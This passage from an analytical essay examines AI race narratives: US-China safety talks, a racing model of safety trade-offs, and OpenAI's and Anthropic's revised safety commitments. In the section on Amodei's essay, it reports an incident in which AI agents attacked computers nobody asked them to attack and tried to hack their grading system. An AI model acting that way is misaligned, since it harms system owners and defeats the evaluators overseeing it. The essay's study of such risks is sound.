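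Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement with few details. The state magazine Beijing Review keeps the term "AI" in its account, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*. It adds that the leaders wanted both countries to use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", which may be a polite complaint about chip controls. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side explained what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other.

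The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the result on American television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

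The broad promise would require an officer to be involved each time a system like Maven picks a target, while under the narrow one a general could approve a campaign and leave software to choose the thousand targets inside it. Bessent was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, so a text published in both languages would be much better evidence than his account of what the two sides accepted.

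### Whether race talk got in the way

Race rhetoric did not block these talks. Trump agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks after saying "whoever wins AI wins". Shortly before the summit, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that global cooperation was unlikely until something went badly wrong. The summit was a modest exception to that prediction. The American rule on rented chips took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

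The two things could coexist because the agreements didn't slow either side down. A hotline doesn't delay model training, and Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Trump refused to go further. A week after Xi's visit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei had proposed slowing the whole industry, and Trump had dismissed the idea within a day.

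This looks like the pattern in the state laws, where measures that don't delay anyone pass. But a cautious government might refuse to limit AI development even if nobody had called it a race. Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on missiles, which satellites can count, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Without a way to check compliance, each side would have reason to fear cheating. So the evidence that the race narrative narrowed the talks is partial at best.

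Small agreements can also prepare the way for larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, even though they were in an undisputed arms race throughout. That took nine years, however, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

### Chinese criticism of the metaphor

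Chinese officials and state media often criticise American talk of an AI race. After Amodei argued in September that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes him alongside Chinese scholars. One of them, Xin Qiang of Fudan University, said that Washington's wish to contain China was pushing aside concerns about safety and long-term risks.

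The Beijing Review article makes the argument more carefully. It treats the rivalry as real but describes a loop, similar to the one Liu and Widder saw in chip policy, that can escalate even if neither side wants it to.

These publications answer to the Chinese state, which would benefit if Americans stopped restricting chips, so their choice of arguments isn't impartial. They also say little about China's contribution to the loop. In 2025 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published an article in which the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". In the summer of 2026, according to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the race. Chinese state media therefore use the race metaphor when China seems to be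 winning, even though they reject it when Americans use it to justify restrictions.

Western critics make nearly the same argument in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues there that domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need can. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the book, thinks competition over AI is inevitable but warns that the arms-race framing sidelines middle powers such as Britain.

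### The Manchester Compact

Britain's government is trying to regain a role in international talks on AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

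Much of this should be acceptable to both powers, since Trump and Xi have already agreed to talk about incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because they are worth little unless they can delay a release, and that power will meet the same objection as the 90-day review. Earlier international statements avoided this problem by requiring very little. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain in 2023, and the only firm commitment Abiri can find in it is to meet again.

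Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September. That order makes sense for a country that fears losing investment if it regulates alone. It also reflects a mild form of the reasoning behind the Regulation Sacrifice, in which each government waits for the others to go first.

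## Companies' safety commitments

If a company holds back a model until it is safe, a rival may release one first, so companies, like governments, have a reason to wait for others to hold back before they do. Several frontier companies have published safety commitments anyway, and California now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind. But OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 rewrote theirs so that more of their promises depend on what rivals do.

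### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

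A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then compares two payoffs:

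- Overtaking gives it about s − Δ, the chance that its hurried AI works.
- Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what the leader's success is worth to the follower.

The follower has no incentive to overtake as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that meets this condition, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

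| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 90% |

The leader wins in every row. A close or hostile follower only makes it win more recklessly.

In the model, both teams know the true numbers, but a real leader has to act on what it believes. Suppose the leader's advantage and the follower's enmity are both 0.5, so the leader could take every precaution and still win. If someone persuades it that the follower is only 0.1 behind and utterly hostile, it will choose a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster will rise from 0% to 90%. The leader would have won without taking that risk. Rather than its own enmity, the leader's choice depends on the follower's, which determines how much the follower would risk to avoid losing. So an American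 company could become less careful because it believes that China is hostile, even if the company has no strong feelings about China.

Accurate information can be dangerous too. In the model, with two fully hostile teams and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is 0% if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if every team knows both. Teams take risks to compensate when they know they are weak, and to keep their lead when they know it is small. This is a reason for caution about publishing estimates of how many months China is behind, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

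The model builds in the winner-take-all version of the race narrative, because only the first AI counts. It also treats safety purely as a disadvantage. Amodei disputes that in his November essay, describing a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract better staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, some precautions help a company at least as much as they hold it back. That is more plausible for publishing research or letting outsiders in than for leaving a finished AI model unreleased.

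### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI sets out its commitments in a document called the Preparedness Framework, which specifies thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards they trigger. In April 2025 it added a provision about other companies. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Before doing so, it promised to:

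- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

The reasoning behind this is sound. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. The trigger is also a released model, which outsiders can examine, so a rumour about a rival's plans is not enough.

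The last condition still permits weak safeguards, though. If OpenAI's protections rate nine out of ten and a careless rival's rate three, OpenAI could drop to four and still be more protective. A third company with the same clause could then point to two competitors with weak safeguards. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject safety recommendations and a board committee oversees them.

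Some critics think the clause hardly matters because the framework already promised so little. A post called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it treats the level of assurance OpenAI needs. When OpenAI published a separate document in 2026 to cover its new legal duties, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

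### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 went further. It defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards that the company had to put in place before its models passed a certain level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote also let the company lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

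On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened so far, but says it is preparing because it thinks the danger is real.

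OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its pledge because of a forecast about rivals. Race narratives supply such forecasts, so they can affect safety commitments before any rival acts.

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
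| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is much better and that Anthropic could copy it at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

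The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation that race narratives describe. Under the promise in the first row, caution lasts as long as the lead does, much as in s = Δ/e. Both promises to delay apply only when there is good evidence, so Anthropic has promised no delay if it is merely unsure how close or how careful its rivals are. A race narrative can therefore prevent these promises from applying by keeping the company unsure about its rivals, even if it convinces no one there.

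Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review them in some cases. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. In April 2026, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Every company has that freedom, and it is weaker than a commitment to pause.

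### "If we stop, someone less careful will build it"

Anthropic's argument for the change applies the inevitability version of the race narrative to companies. Whether the argument is right depends on why the other developers are careless.

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to finish first. The risk of disaster is 10% if the careful company wins and 30% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 20%. If the careful company quits, the risk rises to 30%, and the argument for staying holds. But suppose the careless company cuts corners only because someone is chasing it, and would run a risk of 15% if it had the field to itself. Then quitting lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

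In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams skimp on safety only because they have rivals, so either team in a two-team race could make the outcome safe by leaving. Leaving helps less when there are more teams. If µ (the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety) and e (the enmity between teams) are both 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − 1/n, so one team leaving a five-team race lowers it from 80% to 75%. One company's withdrawal still helps a little, contrary to the claim that it changes nothing.

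Companies differ, and some would probably be careless even without a rival. So the argument for staying in the race can be right, but only if others could build the technology about as soon, if they would be more careless even without competition, and if the company that stays in to be careful remains careful while it competes. Anthropic's revision is a reason to doubt the last condition, since the company loosened a safety promise because of competition it had joined partly to make safer. Its defenders can reply that a company with flexible rules may still be more careful than its rivals. That is possible, but judging companies against their rivals lets the least careful one lower the standard for everyone.

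The argument that others will carry on anyway can also be self-fulfilling, because each company that carries on gives the others a reason to do the same. A company that joins the race to be its most careful member also adds a competitor, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the model, adding a third team with the same settings raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, unless the newcomer is much more careful than the others.

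Restraint also seems to spread from one company to another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first one, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's chief executive also said his company would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access. Those steps took little time, so they don't prove that rivals would copy a pause, but they are some evidence that one company's choices can influence the others.

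### Pacing, but only up to the lead

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

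He proposes that evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI on that year's weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

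The essay ties this plan to a race narrative. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He says those projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

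The condition leaves little time to slow down. Amodei says that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But public estimates put the best open-weight Chinese model about three months behind the best American ones. Even if unreleased American models double that lead, using all of it would allow only six months. To get a year or two, he needs China to slow down as well, or chip controls to hold it back much further. He asks for both, but Anthropic cannot bring about either.

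Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the warning about China "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard, who writes about education, compares the essay to an incomplete argument in a school debate and asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots or electricity. A drone fleet also needs minerals, engineers and trained units, so a higher benchmark score doesn't by itself lead to military domination. Bauschard also shares the worry that a large American lead could frighten Beijing into acting first.

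These are good questions, and the passage Bauschard quotes doesn't answer them. Another objection is weaker. Bauschard says that Amodei fears AI could escape human control but assumes it will stay obedient when he discusses China. But the quoted passage covers both the risk that Chinese projects lose control and what happens if they don't. Bauschard also agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He and Amodei disagree about how much danger a small Chinese lead would bring, and the answer determines how much risk is worth taking to prevent one.

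Others criticized the essay from the opposite side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's "whoever wins" slogan. Karpf focused on who was proposing the slowdown, pointing out that Amodei's company was then winning the race between companies and preparing to go public. It is easier for a leader to recommend a slowdown that applies to everyone, although a leader also has the most to lose if others ignore it.

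### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could "escape human control" while it "races to build it first". They also say that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter.

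The signatories have little else in common. They include Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. A person could sign because they think Anthropic races too hard, or because they see its warnings as a way to win regulation that suits it. The statement is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's reputation for safety had become contentious than that the signatories share a view about racing.

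The word "quietly" is hard to defend for the February change, since Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation. It somewhat better describes a change from May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first had to apply its third safety level. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard for that level no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It lists the amendment in its public record of changes and calls it minor, but few people outside the field would have noticed. The accusation that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it largely describes the company's strategy, which it defends by arguing that someone has to build such AI well.

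Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic planned to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve its models' security and alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But in the same essay, Amodei describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful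 AI first.

The six-week delay is a small test of the inevitability argument, because Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors. If none of them uses the time to overtake it, the company was probably capable of more restraint than it claimed in February. If one does, other developers will cite the delay for years as a reason not to slow down.

### Why the promises weakened

Race narratives have three main rivals as explanations for the changes, and the February revision offers the best evidence for comparing them.

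**Commercial pressure** is consistent with the direction of the change. A promise that could stop a company from training its main product is a liability, particularly if the company is about to sell shares. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says *The Wall Street Journal* oversimplified but wasn't wrong when it blamed competitive pressure for the revision. The new reports, outside reviewers and six-week delay show that commercial interests haven't determined every decision, though these measures cost much less than an open-ended pause would.

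**Vague wording** made the pledge easier to drop, because Anthropic could change it without plainly breaking it. The company had said that its system "implicitly" required a pause, and it had never properly defined the higher safety levels, where a pause was most likely. But staff had described the policy as firm, according to a reply to the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The critic who wrote it recalls Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The vague wording doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted to change the pledge.

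**New evidence about risk** is the explanation that Anthropic stresses most. Anthropic wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models had come out before it finished. This is a good reason to replace fixed thresholds with broader arguments about safety, but not to stop promising to wait, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason for caution. Anthropic itself had previously applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure.

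The timing fits both the ambiguity and the commercial motive. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It dropped the pledge two weeks later, when keeping it was about to become expensive and the tests that would trigger it were becoming hard to interpret.

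There is still direct evidence that beliefs about rivals mattered. The policy gives the collective action problem as the reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to *Business Insider*. The head of Google DeepMind had recently said he, too, doubted that any one company could slow down without help from regulators.

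A company with purely commercial motives would have had every reason to give the same public justifications, and Anthropic did face real competition. So there is only partial evidence that the inevitability version of the race narrative changed what Anthropic promised. The evidence is strongest for the timing of the decision. Anthropic acted before any rival had forced the choice on it, because it expected that one would. Internal records showing that the company considered keeping the pledge until a careless rival appeared, and why it decided against that, would make the case much stronger.

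There is only weak evidence that the race with China led companies to weaken these promises. Anthropic did not mention China when it announced the revision, and OpenAI's clause refers to any frontier developer. Anthropic blamed the lack of federal safety rules on a political climate that had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", and without such rules it had no assurance that its competitors would wait. If talk of beating China helped to create that climate, it may have weakened the companies' promises indirectly, by discouraging laws that would have let them keep those promises without falling behind competitors.
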